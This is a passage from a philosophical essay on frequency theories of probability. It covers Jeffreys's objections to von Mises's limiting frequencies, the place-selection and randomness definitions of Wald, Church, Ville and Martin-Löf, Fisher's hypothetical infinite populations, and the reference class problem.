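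Jeffreys corrected the conclusion in section 2.13 of his book. He let the margin shrink as the number of trials grows, slowly enough that the probabilities of exceeding it still have a finite sum. For example, a margin of one divided by the fourth root of the number of trials is 0.1 after 10,000 trials and 0.01 after a hundred million. He concluded that the ratio tends to r with probability 1, a result that the Italian mathematician F. P. Cantelli had proved in 1916. But Jeffreys called this "still a probability theorem". A probability of 0 does not make a proposition impossible. If a quantity is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1, the probability that it is exactly 1/2 is 0, but it could still be 1/2. Similarly, a fair coin could land heads forever, although the probability of this is 0.

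A person who believes in Jeffreys's degrees of reasonable belief can therefore be practically certain of a limit, if the trials are random and the chance stays the same. Someone who defines probability as a limit cannot use the theorem to justify the definition, because "with probability 1" would then have to mean a limit in some further series. Von Mises agreed that the theorem could not replace his assumption that the limit exists. He argued that one must choose a way of measuring sets of series before calling the series without the expected limit negligible, and that many ways are possible. Suppose we write 1 when a die shows six and 0 when it does not. The French mathematician Émile Borel had proved that, on a common measure, almost all series of 0s and 1s have the limit 1/2, which would make it almost certain that a fair die shows six half the time. To get 1/6, we have to choose a measure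 that gives a six a probability of 1/6 on each throw from the start.

### Idealisation in geometry and physics

Von Mises defended the assumption by comparing it with others that scientists make. He wrote that every straight line we meet is finite, but geometry needs infinite ones because the notion of parallels has no meaning without them. In the same way, a collective is a theoretical model of the finite sequences we observe. Broad reports that von Mises also cited velocity, which physicists determine by experiment even though it is a limit. These comparisons answer the simplest version of Jeffreys's complaint.

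The Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti objected in 1937 that the comparison does not hold. Scientific theories predict exactly what would happen if their assumptions were exactly true, so when measurements of a triangle disagree with geometry, we can blame the instruments or the drawing. But even if the coin and the tosses are perfect, a probability of 1/2 does not exclude 600 heads in 1,000 tosses, or any other number. Hubert (2021), in *Reviving Frequentism*, accepts the objection, although he wants to save a frequency theory. Von Mises could reply that 600 heads is a very rare result, but on his definition "rare" again refers to the limit in an endless series of sets of 1,000 tosses, and any finite number of those sets might all be exceptional. A frequentist who wants a prediction about actual tosses has to add a rule, for instance that very improbable events do not happen in practice.

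Broad asked what entitles us to conclude, from how often a die has shown six so far, that the proportion would approach some definite value if the throws went on for ever. Any rational ground for this conclusion must involve principles of probability in another sense of the word. Broad did not consider this fatal to von Mises, who had defined only the kind of probability that mathematicians calculate, but it does mean that von Mises cannot do without the other kind. Jeffreys made the same point about statisticians who call a step "reasonable" when they cannot prove it, and who thereby use the notion that their definitions were meant to exclude.

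*A unified interpretation of probability* (2026) presents the stabilisation of frequencies as a hypothesis that experience supports as strongly as any in natural science, and denies that it has to be stated in terms of convergence at infinity. John Kerrich, for example, tossed a coin 10,000 times and got 5,067 heads. This answers the charge of legislating about experiments in advance, because the hypothesis rests on experiments already made. But it replaces the limit definition with a claim about long but finite series. The paper adds that if the frequency in a genuinely probabilistic experiment did not settle, we would look for a cause and keep the law. Physicists probably would do this, but they would then be treating the law as more credible than any single contrary result, and the credibility of a law is not a frequency in a series of trials.

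### Projecting the observed frequency

The German philosopher Hans Reichenbach, who also defined probability as a limit, proposed a rule for estimating it, which is to suppose that the limit is close to the frequency observed so far and to correct the estimate as results come in. He did not try to prove that a limit exists. He argued that if it does, anyone who follows the rule will eventually come within any chosen distance of it and stay there, and that if it does not, no method could find it, so we lose nothing by using the rule.

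This is a good answer to the charge that the definition can never be of any use, but it justifies too many rules. Laplace's rule of succession estimates the chance of another success, after m successes in n trials, as (m + 1)/(n + 2). After three successes in three trials, Laplace's estimate is 4/5 and Reichenbach's is 1, but the difference between the two rules shrinks to zero as the trials continue, so they lead to the same limit. Another rule could give 0.9 for every question during the first million trials and use the observed frequency after that. All these rules are certain to succeed eventually if a limit exists. Since a person can always be at an early stage of an infinite series, eventual success is no reason to prefer one estimate over another today.

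Reichenbach preferred the uncorrected frequency because it was the simplest rule, and he regarded choosing the simplest rule as a matter of convenience. Jeffreys had already rejected convenience as an explanation of why people trust simple laws. In Jeffreys's theory, the choice between Laplace's rule and Reichenbach's depends on what one has reason to believe before the trials. A gardener who knows that most packets contain a single variety can reasonably think the probability that the fourth seed is yellow is higher than 4/5. Under Reichenbach's rule, she can use this knowledge only if she can express it as a frequency in another series.

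### What the frequency would be

Most real series of trials are short. Jeffreys noted that a coin tossed often enough would wear unevenly, so conditions would not stay the same even in an endless series of tosses. Frequentists usually respond by defining probability as the limit that the frequency would have if the trials went on forever under the same conditions, a view called hypothetical frequentism. One reason to use an infinite series, as Pruss (2012) points out in *Defending infinitary frequentism from some arguments*, is that a finite series can only give fractions, whereas probabilities in quantum physics may be irrational numbers.

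Jeffreys remarked that the limit definition gives a value only if one makes a hypothesis about what the result would be. The philosopher Alan Hájek developed the case against such hypotheses in *Fifteen Arguments against Hypothetical Frequentism* (2009). Pruss defends a theory of this general kind against some of the arguments, but still considers fourteen of them strong against the standard version.

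Perhaps the most damaging objection is that nothing could make a statement about the imaginary series true. Hájek supposes that somebody tosses a coin only once and gets heads. If the coin really is a chance device, a second toss might have landed either way, and nothing makes "it would have been heads" true and "it would have been tails" false. But if there is no fact about how the second toss would have landed, there is none about the whole infinite series.

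A hypothetical frequentist can reply that we don't need a fact about each toss, only that every series that might have occurred has the same limit, just as we can say that a dropped glass would break without saying where each splinter would land. But the possible series don't all have the same limit. Jeffreys's list of them includes heads for ever and the series of growing blocks. To say that the limit would be 1/2, we have to set these series aside, and the natural reason for doing so is that together they have probability 0, which makes the definition of probability circular.

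Another of Hájek's arguments extends the 1919 point about order. In a finite class the proportion is the same however one lists the members, but in an infinite class the limiting proportion may depend on the order. Throws of a die happen one after another, but von Mises also applied his definition to healthy men of forty, marking 1 for each man who reaches forty-one and 0 for each who does not. The actual death rate among such men does not depend on the order in which they are listed. Yet if there were infinitely many of them, with infinitely many survivors and infinitely many deaths, one could list them so that the proportion of survivors tended to 0.99, or to 0.5.

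Hubert tries to meet the objections with a theory that he calls typicality frequentism. He starts from a deterministic physical theory, such as Newton's mechanics. In such a theory the state of the universe at the beginning, x, settles every later toss of a coin, so there is a fact about how a second toss would have landed. He then takes a measure λ on the set of possible initial states, which distinguishes large sets of states from small ones. Write X_k(x) for the result of toss number k in the universe that starts from x, with 1 for tails and 0 for heads. Tails has the probability p if the tosses are repeatable without end in principle and are uncorrelated, and if for every ε greater than 0

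λ( | (X₁(x) + ... + X_N(x))/N − p | < ε ) → 1 as N → ∞.

In words, the proportion of tails is close to p in almost all possible universes when the series is long enough. Physicists use similar reasoning to explain why ice melts in a warm room and never re-forms there. They point out that almost all microscopic states of the ice and the room lead to melting.

Unlike von Mises's definition, the theory constrains finite runs. Hubert cites an inequality by which, in at least 99 per cent of universes as measured by λ, the proportion of tails in a million tosses will be within 0.01 of 1/2. He concedes that some initial states would give a fair coin 95 per cent heads, or no regular frequency at all. The inhabitants of such a universe would always observe the wrong frequency, though the probability would still be 1/2. Probability on this theory is therefore not the limit of the frequency in one's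 own world, as it was for Venn and von Mises.

The theory depends heavily on the choice of λ. Hubert uses a standard measure from statistical mechanics, and notes that any measure that gives size zero to the same sets makes the same results typical. This partly answers von Mises's objection that measures which differ on these sets are equally legitimate. But we still need a reason to expect our universe to be a typical one. Hubert describes the states as intrinsically "equally likely" (the quotation marks are his), and says that his measure replaces the old principle of indifference. If the phrase means only that λ counts the states equally, it gives us no reason to expect typical results. If it means that we should expect each state equally, it is a judgement of reasonable belief. Hubert leaves some uses of the word "probability" to other interpretations.

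Steeger (2022), in *Hypothetical frequencies as approximations*, responds to Hájek by doing without the infinite series. The surface area of a sphere of radius r divided by its volume is 3/r, which tends to 0 as r grows. Zero is a good approximation to this ratio for very large spheres, even though there is no such thing as an infinite sphere. Steeger proposes to treat probabilities in the same way, as limiting values that approximately describe the frequencies in finite classes. On this view, Hájek's objections show only that an infinite series of tosses is a bad model of a finite one. For example, the death rate in an actual population is not ambiguous just because one could rearrange an imaginary infinite population.

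This removes Jeffreys's initial premise, that the definition requires an infinite number of observations. But his point that no law connects the terms of a random series still applies. We know that 3/r tends to 0 because we have the formula, whereas past tosses do not provide a formula for later ones. A statistician has to choose a mathematical model with the right limit and then judge whether the actual frequencies are close enough to it, much as Neyman did with his probability sets. Short series also remain a problem. If a well-made coin gives seven heads in ten tosses and is then melted down, its actual frequency is 0.7, but most people would still say that its probability of heads was about 1/2. Steeger could count its tosses together with those of similar coins, but then the value depends on which coins we regard as similar.

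## Whether a random sequence must have a limit

Jeffreys held that a fair coin could produce a series with no limit, because heads and tails both remain possible at every toss. He therefore charged that the necessary existence of the limit "denies the possibility of complete randomness".

The step from single tosses to whole sequences is not valid as it stands. The claim that the frequency of heads will tend to 1/2 excludes many infinite sequences, but it allows either result at every toss, whatever came before, because a limit does not depend on any finite run. Jeffreys's conclusion follows only if we also assume that a whole sequence is possible whenever every finite beginning of it is. That is plausible for a coin, but von Mises could reject it without contradicting himself, although he did have to explain what he meant by "random".

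### Collectives and place selection

Von Mises applied the word to sequences of results. Write 1 for heads and 0 for tails. An infinite sequence of 1s and 0s is a collective if it meets two conditions:

1. The proportion of 1s among the first n terms tends to a limit p.
2. The proportion of 1s tends to the same limit in every infinite sequence that somebody could extract from it by a place selection.

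A place selection is a rule for deciding whether to keep a term based on its position and the earlier results, but not on the term itself or later ones. In his 1941 paper, von Mises gives the example of keeping a term in a prime-numbered position if the term before it is 0, and a term in any other position if the term before it is 1. A gambler could use such a rule to choose which tosses to bet on. Von Mises based the second condition on the experience that no gambler's system of this kind works.

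The sequence 1 0 1 0 1 0 ... meets the first condition, with a limit of 1/2, but not the second, because the odd-numbered terms are all 1s. Von Mises needed the second condition to derive the ordinary rules of probability. For example, if a 1 has probability p, two successive 1s should have probability p². In a collective, a proportion p of the terms are 1s. Keeping each term that follows a 1 is a place selection, so a proportion p of those terms are also 1s. So a proportion p² of all terms are 1s followed by another 1. In the alternating sequence, two successive 1s never occur.

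### Which rules to allow

The definition of a collective fails if every mathematical rule counts as a place selection. Suppose the results begin 1 0 0 1 1 0 1 0. The rule "keep terms 1, 4, 5, 7 and so on", which lists the positions of all the 1s, depends only on position. Nobody could know this list in advance, but in the abstract sense of "rule" there is one for every sequence. It selects only 1s, so no sequence with a limit strictly between 0 and 1, such as one for a coin, would be a collective.

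Von Mises knew that he had not proved his conditions consistent, according to *On the history of martingales in the study of randomness* (Bienvenu, Shafer and Shen, 2009). Three writers, including Reichenbach and Karl Popper, proposed allowing only rules that depend on a fixed number of immediately preceding results. Sequences that meet this weaker condition exist, but one can calculate them term by term, and von Mises would not call a predictable sequence random.

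Abraham Wald proposed a different restriction in 1935 after hearing Popper speak at a mathematical seminar in Vienna. He observed that any one system of arithmetic has only countably many formulas, which means they can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on. Such a system can therefore express only countably many selection rules. In a 1937 paper, he proved that for any countable set of rules and any p between 0 and 1, there are infinitely many collectives with the limit p.

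This follows from the law of large numbers. If tosses are independent and each has probability p of heads, the tosses that a gambler keeps under any one rule are also independent with the same probability of heads. The probability that the frequency of heads among them fails to tend to p is therefore 0. By countable additivity, the probability that it fails for at least one rule on a countable list is also 0, so there are sequences in which the frequency tends to p under every rule on the list.

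Wald also showed how to construct collectives from the rules. Suppose the two rules are "keep the even-numbered terms" and "keep each term that follows a 1". Before choosing each term, we check which rules would keep it. We choose 1 if the number of earlier terms kept by exactly the same rules (possibly neither) is even, and 0 if it is odd.

| Term | Kept under | Earlier terms with the same note | Result | 1s so far |
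|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | neither | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | E and F | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| 3 | F | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| 4 | E and F | 1 | 0 | 3 |
| 5 | neither | 1 | 0 | 3 |
| 6 | E | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| 7 | F | 1 | 0 | 4 |
| 8 | E | 1 | 0 | 4 |

After this the eight results repeat forever. Half of all the terms are 1s. In each block of eight, the even-numbered terms are 1 0 1 0 and the terms that follow a 1 are 1 1 0 0, so both rules leave the frequency at 1/2. The sequence is a collective only with respect to E and F, since selecting terms 1, 9, 17 and so on would give only 1s. Wald dealt with a countable list of rules by adding them one at a time, at intervals long enough that the additions did not disturb the limit.

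Von Mises accepted Wald's result as proof that his own theory was consistent. He argued that a calculation in probability uses only a finite number of selections, so one could replace the collective with a definite sequence of Wald's kind and carry out every step on that sequence. He concluded that no contradiction could arise.

Wald had not settled which countable set of rules to use. In 1940 the American logician Alonzo Church proposed allowing all the computable rules, meaning those that a person or machine could apply by following a fixed set of instructions. There are only countably many sets of instructions, so Wald's result shows that collectives in Church's sense exist. But no computer program could print one, because a gambler could run the program ahead of the tosses and keep exactly the 1s.

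Church's definition partly answers Jeffreys's point that a random series has no law from which to find a limit. The terms of a Church collective obey no computable law, yet their frequency has a limit. Without a law, however, no one can work out the limit in advance.

### Ville's objection

In the table, the 1s never fall behind the 0s, so their frequency approaches 1/2 without dropping below it. With a real fair coin, according to the ordinary theory, the lead will switch sides infinitely often with probability 1. Jean Ville, a French mathematician who attended the same seminar, showed that this fault remains whatever countable set of rules one adopts, because there is always a collective whose frequency approaches its limit from one side. He announced the result in 1936 and published his proofs in 1939.

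Ville argued that if no gambling system can succeed, the ban should also cover systems in which the gambler varies her stakes. Suppose tails never outnumber heads at any point in some Church collective. The lead of heads over tails must then grow beyond any bound. If it kept returning to some lowest value, then from some point on every toss just after a return would be a head, and a gambler could pick out those tosses by a computable rule, which a Church collective does not allow. Now suppose a gambler starts with £1 and stakes £1 on heads at every toss, at even odds. She always has £1 plus the lead, so she never goes broke and her wealth grows without limit. Her average profit per toss shrinks to zero, so her success does not show up in the limiting frequencies.

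The mathematician Maurice Fréchet used Ville's result against von Mises at a conference in Geneva in 1937. Wald protested that critics who had blamed the theory for excluding some sequences were now blaming it for not excluding enough. Von Mises accepted the theorem but saw no reason to change his definition. This was justified if he wanted only a theory of frequencies, but Ville's stricter requirement fits the argument from gambling systems better.

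Ville's approach also gives a better reply to Jeffreys than von Mises had. Suppose that a coin's frequency of heads has no limit and rises above 0.6 again and again. A gambler who always stakes a fifth of her capital on heads multiplies it by 1.2 after each head and by 0.8 after each tail. If there are 600 heads in the first 1,000 tosses, her capital has grown by a factor of 1.2⁶⁰⁰ × 0.8⁴⁰⁰, which is more than 500 million. When the frequency next rises above 0.6, she is richer still. She can make similar bets for any other margin above or below 1/2, and divide her capital among them at the start. The German mathematician Claus-Peter Schnorr later proved that a computable strategy wins exponentially fast against any sequence that breaks the law of large numbers. A gambler can thus easily exploit a sequence without a limit, so it seems odd to count such a sequence as completely random.

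In this reply, the gambler bets at even odds, which are fair only if the probability of heads is 1/2. Ville's definition therefore starts from a probability and identifies the sequences that are random with respect to it, so it cannot define that probability as a limit.

### Martin-Löf's tests

In *The Definition of Random Sequences* (1966), Per Martin-Löf replaced selection rules and bets with statistical tests. For a fair coin, a test is a computer program for detecting a property that has probability 0. Given any small number ε, the program lists finite beginnings such that every sequence with the property starts with one of them. The total probability of the listed beginnings must be at most ε. To test for "heads for ever", for example, the program can list ten heads in a row for ε = 1/1,000, since that run has a probability of 1/1,024, and longer runs for smaller values of ε. A sequence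 fails a test if, for every ε, it starts with one of the listed beginnings.

Martin-Löf called a sequence random if it passes every such test. For any one test, the sequences that fail have a total probability of 0. Since there are only countably many programs, and so only countably many tests, the probability that a sequence of fair tosses fails at least one test is also 0. Random sequences therefore exist, and a fair coin produces one with probability 1. Martin-Löf also proved that there is a universal test, and any sequence that passes it passes all the others.

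Such a program can test for sequences in which the relative frequency of 1s has no limit, or approaches its limit from one side only. In every Martin-Löf random sequence, therefore, the relative frequency of 1s has a limit of 1/2, and the 1s and 0s each take the lead infinitely often. The existence of the limit is a theorem in Martin-Löf's theory, whereas von Mises had to include it in his definition. The theory also works for biased coins, but again one must specify the probability first.

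### Random processes and random sequences

A chance process can have an orderly result. With a fair coin, a hundred heads in a row are just as probable as any particular jumble of heads and tails, since each has a probability of 1/2¹⁰⁰. A person can also produce a disorderly sequence without chance, by copying it from a printed table. These cases count against the common assumption that a thing is random exactly when it happens by chance, a thesis that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Chance versus Randomness* examines.

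Jeffreys used "random" to describe a process in which earlier results make no difference to later ones, while von Mises, Church and Martin-Löf used it to describe sequences. Von Mises's definition allows a coin to produce a sequence without a limit, but such a sequence would not be a collective, and the word "probability" would have no meaning for it. Jeffreys's charge therefore does not count against the definition.

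Jeffreys's objection does count against the further claim that the tosses of an actual coin would form a collective if they went on for ever. If the coin is a chance process, nothing guarantees this. It would be natural to say that they would form one with probability 1, but von Mises could not say so without a prior notion of probability. He conceded in 1941 that "nothing can be said against" this weaker claim from an empirical standpoint, because nobody ever observes an infinite series. The same fact limits Jeffreys's complaint that von Mises ruled out possible experimental results in advance, since no experiment could show that a series has no limit. The disagreement does not affect what either of them would expect to observe.

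The mathematical repairs do not show that coins or dice produce collectives. They also do not help someone predict the next result from a thousand earlier ones, because a Martin-Löf random sequence, like any other series with a limit, can begin with any finite run.

Kolmogorov shared Jeffreys's view of this difficulty. According to *Randomness, exchangeability, and conformal prediction* (2025), he thought that nobody could cleanly apply von Mises's infinite sequences to the real world. In a 1963 paper he wrote that limiting frequencies do nothing to justify using probability theory, because the number of trials is always finite in practice. He still thought that the theory's application must depend on frequencies in some form. He proposed to call a large finite sequence random if the frequency stays nearly the same in every large part of it that a simple rule can pick out. This is possible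 because there are only a few simple rules.

Two years later he published a measure of complexity. The complexity of a sequence is the length of the shortest program that generates it, and he suggested calling the most complex sequences random. A short program can print a million alternating 1s and 0s, whereas a million tosses of a fair coin will almost certainly need a program about as long as the list of results. The measure depends on the programming language, however. If K_A(x) is the complexity of the sequence x in a suitably general language A, and K_B(x) its complexity in another language B, then

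K_A(x) ≤ K_B(x) + c,

where c is a constant that does not depend on x. For very long sequences we can ignore c. For a hundred tosses it may be larger than any difference we want to measure, and Bienvenu and colleagues conclude that the complexity of one particular sequence has no definite meaning. So even the finite theory does not say whether a short run of real tosses is random.

### Laws that require random sequences

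Jeffreys objected to the assumption that a random sequence must have a limiting frequency. Some philosophers now defend it as part of a law of nature. An ordinary chance law might give each atom of a certain kind a probability of 1/2 of decaying within an hour. As Jeffreys said of random trials, such a law permits every sequence of results, with any limiting frequency or none. Barrett and Chen (2023), in *Algorithmic Randomness and Probabilistic Laws*, propose instead a law stating that the actual history is Martin-Löf random with respect to a given probability. Histories without the right limit are then physically impossible.

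This makes the assumption a hypothesis about the world, rather than part of the meaning of "probability" that people would have to accept before making any experiment, and laws of nature normally rule things out. But Barrett and Chen acknowledge drawbacks. The results are no longer fully independent, because the law restricts which of them can occur together over the whole history. The law also permits every finite initial sequence of results, so it does not by itself determine how strongly to expect a given result at the next trial.

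Barrett, Chen and Lopez-Wild (2026), in *Algorithmic Randomness and Physical Typicality*, apply the idea to Bohmian mechanics, a version of quantum theory in which particles always have definite positions and their initial positions determine the result of every later measurement. For example, a particle that starts in the top half of its wave packet goes up when it passes through a magnet, and one that starts in the bottom half goes down. To recover the statistics of quantum theory, physicists usually add that the initial positions are typical according to a certain measure. Barrett and colleagues object that a measure gives the sizes of sets of possible worlds but does not determine what makes a single world typical. We also can't define a typical world as one that belongs to no set of measure zero, because every world belongs to one. They propose instead the law that the initial positions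 are Martin-Löf random with respect to the measure. Under this law, if each result has a probability of 1/2, its limiting frequency is certain to be 1/2, not merely 1/2 with probability 1.

They also have to restrict the rules, much as Church did, because someone who knew the particles' exact positions could turn the magnet each time so that every particle went up. The frequencies are therefore certain only for series of measurements that follow a computable procedure. Barrett and colleagues argue that this covers any experiment that people can specify and repeat.

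To get from the limit to a single trial, they assume that a person's beliefs are exchangeable, which means that the order of the results makes no difference to their probability. *Algorithmic Randomness, Exchangeability, and the Principal Principle* (Barrett and Chen, 2025) uses the same assumption to derive the rule that a person who knows the chance of an event should believe in it to that degree. Suppose a woman is certain that the limiting frequency of heads is 1/2, and her beliefs are exchangeable. She must then give every toss the same probability of heads, q, so the proportion of heads she expects in any number of tosses is also q. Since she is certain that the proportion tends to 1/2, q must be 1/2. The same reasoning applies after she has seen some results, because her beliefs about the remaining tosses are still exchangeable.

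Without exchangeability the conclusion does not follow. A person could be certain of the limit and still expect the next ten tosses to land heads, since ten tosses do not affect the limit. Barrett and colleagues call exchangeability a modest assumption about induction, and few people would reject it for a well-made coin. But it is a judgement about what to expect from future trials, so predicting a toss requires a notion of reasonable belief even when a law guarantees the limit.

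## Fisher's hypothetical infinite population and the choice of reference class

R. A. Fisher also identified probability with a frequency. He imagined an infinite collection of possible results, rather than a sequence of trials, and defined the probability of a result as its proportion in that collection.

Fisher used this population to explain how statisticians summarize data. In *On the Mathematical Foundations of Theoretical Statistics* (1922) he wrote that statistical methods serve to reduce data, because nobody can take in a mass of figures. Suppose an army doctor has measured the heights of 1,000 recruits. A statistician replaces the thousand numbers with their mean and their standard deviation, which measures how widely they spread around the mean. Fisher explained the purpose of these two numbers by treating the recruits as a random sample from an imaginary infinite population whose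 heights follow the normal curve exactly. The population's mean and standard deviation fix the whole curve, so anything in the sample that helps to estimate them is relevant information, and the statistician can discard the rest. The population has to be infinite because a finite set of heights gives only a histogram with steps, and getting a smooth curve requires ever more people and ever narrower intervals.

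In the same paper, Fisher explained that a die has a probability of 1/6 of showing a five if exactly one-sixth of an infinite number of throws, all made with the die in its original condition, would be fives. This does not mean that exactly one of any six throws will be a five, or exactly a million of any six million. Fisher's definition deals with Jeffreys's remark about worn coins, since the throws are imaginary and do not wear out the die.

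Fisher also held that it is never false to treat a set of independent measurements as a random sample from an infinite population, because they are always a random sample of what the same causes would produce. A statistician should therefore ask, "Of what population is this a random sample?" The question is useful because it may lead the doctor to realise that his figures describe men who volunteer for the army, not men in general. But answering it does not show that a sample is random in any demanding sense, because a suitable population can be found for every sample. If the recruiting officer turned short men away, the heights are still a random sample from the population of men he would have accepted.

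### A ratio of two infinite numbers

Jeffreys objected that a proportion in an infinite population has no definite value, and cited two notes by the mathematician William Burnside, from 1925 and 1926. The proportion depends on how we arrange the members. We can match each five in Fisher's population of die throws with five throws of other numbers, which suggests a probability of 1/6, or with only one, which suggests 1/2. Jeffreys added that we must then assume the product rule separately, because we can't derive it from ratios that have no definite value.

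Fisher had already tried to meet this difficulty. In the prefatory note to *Theory of statistical estimation* (1925) he admitted that the idea of an infinite hypothetical population "requires a more precise logical specification", which Burnside's comments had persuaded him to supply. In his example, a mouse with a probability of one half of being white is regarded as one of an infinite number of mice that similar parents of the same age might have produced in the same environment. By "infinite" he meant the condition approached as a finite number increases without end.

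Fisher's construction starts with a finite population of N mice, some of them white. We imagine lining them up in every possible order and call the first n mice in each line a sample. We can then count the proportion of lines whose sample contains, say, two white mice. Fisher believed, correctly but without giving a proof, that this proportion approaches a definite value as N grows, provided the proportion of white mice in the population also approaches a definite value. The figures below are for samples of two from a population that is half white.

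| Mice in the population | Proportion of samples with two white mice |
|---|---|
| 4 | 0.1667 |
| 10 | 0.2222 |
| 100 | 0.2475 |
| 1,000 | 0.2497 |
| Limit | 0.25 |

Fisher's definition, as he explained it in 1925, does not require dividing one infinite number by another. The product rule also holds exactly in each finite population, so it holds in the limit. Jeffreys's two mathematical objections therefore fail against this definition. When Jeffreys repeated the charge of indeterminacy in 1948, he cited Burnside's notes but did not mention Fisher's construction.

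Steeger uses a geometrical example to show why both Burnside and Fisher had a point. If we stretch a ball of radius 1 into a longer and longer ellipsoid, the ratio of its surface area to its volume approaches 3π/4, or about 2.36. If we lengthen a cylinder of radius 1, the ratio approaches 2. Both solids approach the same infinitely long cylinder, so that cylinder has no definite ratio. In the same way, an infinite set of mice has no proportion of white ones until we specify the sequence of finite populations that approaches it.

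Fisher's construction, however, starts from the fraction of white mice and does not supply it. For this reason, Jeffreys regarded the infinite population as a superfluous postulate. Suppose a geneticist wants to test whether the probability is 1/2 and finds three white mice among ten. On that hypothesis, the probability of exactly three is 120/1,024, or about 0.12. She gets this figure from the addition and product rules, without counting any population, and would get the same one if she left "chance" undefined. Fisher could reply that he introduced the population to give the word "probability" a meaning, not to change the arithmetic. That is a fair reply, but he must still explain what makes a statement about imaginary mice true, as every hypothetical frequentist must.

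### A large finite population

Jeffreys thought that Fisher's definition would be workable if it used a large finite population instead of an infinite one, made up of the results one would obtain in a stated number of trials under the conditions of the experiment. One could then prove the addition and product rules, and nobody would have to choose between different lists of possible cases.

Fisher had rejected finite populations in 1925 for two reasons. First, drawing a white mouse from a finite population leaves a smaller proportion of white mice for the next draw, whereas the geneticist wants to suppose that one mouse's colour does not affect another's. Second, a probability may be an irrational number, but a proportion in a finite population cannot be. Jeffreys considered the dependence on population size trivial if the population is much larger than the sample, and the table supports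 him. With 1,000 mice, the error for a sample of two is only 0.0003.

The philosopher Alan Hájek's *Fifteen Arguments against Finite Frequentism* (1997), to which his paper on hypothetical frequencies is the sequel, objects to a simpler definition that identifies a probability with the actual frequency in a finite class. On this definition, a coin tossed once and then destroyed would have a probability of heads of either 0 or 1. A coin tossed an odd number of times could not be fair, because heads and tails could not come up equally often. Hájek's verdict, which Steeger quotes, is "good methodology, bad analysis". Actual frequencies are good evidence about probabilities, but it is hard to believe that a coin's fairness depends on whether somebody tosses it once more.

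Jeffreys's suggestion avoids the worst of this, because his finite population is imaginary. A coin that lands only once can still have a population of a million possible tosses. If the population were 1,000,001 tosses, the probability of heads could not be exactly 1/2, but it could differ from 1/2 by less than one in a million. The greater difficulty is that no particular number of heads is the one that "would" result. According to the ordinary theory, the probability that a million tosses of a fair coin will give exactly 500,000 heads is only about 0.0008. The number will typically differ from that by several hundred, and a second million tosses would probably give a different number again. Jeffreys wrote that the numbers in such a population "might well be unique", which concedes too much to Fisher. Someone who defines a probability as the result of a million imaginary tosses must either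 accept that almost no fair coin has a probability of exactly 1/2, or choose the proportion first and imagine tosses that fit it.

Jeffreys also objected that the actual observations would have to be a random sample from the population, and "random" brings back the notion of equal probability. Suppose a bag holds 500 white balls and 500 black ones. Someone who draws them all without replacement must end with equal numbers. But if she happens to draw all the white ones first, every sample from the first half of the draws is entirely white. The proportion in the bag is therefore no guide to an early sample unless the different orders are equally probable, or nearly so.

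He also doubted whether one could validly apply randomness to "what must in any case be the first sample". A scientist's ten observations are the first ten she makes, not a selection from a million existing ones, and the others are imaginary. Fisher's 1925 construction takes the first n members of every possible line of mice, and so treats all the orders alike. Treating them alike is a judgement of exchangeability, which cannot be derived from a proportion.

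### Events that happen only once

One of Wrinch and Jeffreys's main objections to Venn, in 1919, was that science also deals with events that cannot recur. Astronomers of the time discussed whether the solar system formed when a larger star passed close to the sun and tore material out of it, a theory Jeffreys himself worked on. Wrinch and Jeffreys argued that on Venn's definition nobody could call this theory probable, or call it improbable that the universe of stars is symmetrical. They called the indefinite repetition of such enormous objects "utterly fantastic", yet they found the notion of probability particularly valuable to science in these cases.

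To assess the theory that a passing star produced the planets, a frequentist can look for a related event that repeats. Astronomers can estimate how often stars pass close to one another, and this frequency is relevant to the theory, but it is not the probability that the theory is true. Close encounters might be very rare and the theory still be true, if no other process could have produced the planets. Fisher's population of everything that the same causes would produce does not help either. That population consists of solar systems produced by passing stars if the theory is true, and contains none of them if it is false, so we would need to know whether the theory is true before choosing the population.

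Fisher accepted this consequence. In *The Logic of Inductive Inference* (1935) he described the inferences of classical probability as deductions from fully known populations to samples. To give a probability to a hypothesis about an unknown population, one has to assume that the population was drawn at random from a "population of populations", and he thought nobody was entitled to assume this. For reasoning from samples to populations he used likelihood instead, which he called "a measure of rational belief". So Fisher agreed with Jeffreys that scientists need to measure how reasonable it is to believe a hypothesis, but he denied that the measure is a probability.

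For Jeffreys, a hypothesis about the solar system has a probability in the same sense as a hypothesis about a coin. This does not determine the probability's value, and Wrinch and Jeffreys gave none for the solar system.

### People who belong to several classes

Even an ordinary event such as a person's death raises a difficulty for frequency theories. Suppose Margaret is sixty, smokes, and swims every morning. An insurance company wants to know the probability that she will die within a year, and has these (invented) records.

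| Group | Women | Deaths in a year | Death rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| All women of sixty | 100,000 | 800 | 0.8% |
| Smokers among them | 20,000 | 320 | 1.6% |
| Swimmers among them | 10,000 | 40 | 0.4% |
| Smokers who also swim | 1,000 | No record | Unknown |

Margaret belongs to all four groups. The first three rates are equally good facts about frequencies, but they differ by a factor of up to four. This is the reference class problem. The records do not show that the missing rate lies between 0.4 and 1.6 per cent. The table is consistent with none of the 1,000 smokers who swim having died, and also with all 40 of the swimmers who died having been smokers, which would make the rate 4 per cent.

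In the preface to *The Logic of Chance*, Venn held that logic, and probability with it, is about the laws of things and not the laws of our minds. But he had already recognised that every individual thing has an indefinite number of properties and so belongs to an indefinite number of classes. He imagined that nine Englishmen out of ten suffer from living in Madeira, while nine consumptives out of ten benefit from it, and asked whether a consumptive Englishman named John Smith should go there. Both proportions apply to him, and they lead to opposite advice. Venn thought that figures for a narrower class are generally better as long as there are enough of them. This is sensible practical advice, but how many are enough is a matter of judgement that the series of cases does not settle.

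Reichenbach gave similar advice. He held that if a person belongs to two overlapping classes and nobody has figures for the overlap, there is no formal solution and we have to collect more information. The insurance company could do this by finding out how many of the 1,000 women died. But Margaret also has a job, a medical history and two long-lived parents. Each further fact makes the class smaller and its death rate less reliable. A complete description fits only Margaret, and the frequency of death in a class of one is either 0 or 1, as with the coin tossed once.

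In practice the company would use a statistical model. If smoking doubles the death rate and swimming halves it, and the two effects multiply, then Margaret's rate is 0.8 × 2 × ½ = 0.8 per cent. Most actuaries would find this more sensible than 1.6 or 0.4 per cent. But it depends on a hypothesis about how the two effects combine, not on a count of women like Margaret.

### Subsets that one can recognise

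Fisher proposed a way to choose the class in *The Nature of Probability* (1958), an address that he had given at Michigan State University the year before. He laid down three requirements for a correct statement of probability:

1. There is a measurable reference set, which may consist of events or of propositions.
2. The subject of the statement belongs to that set.
3. Nobody can recognise a relevant subset.

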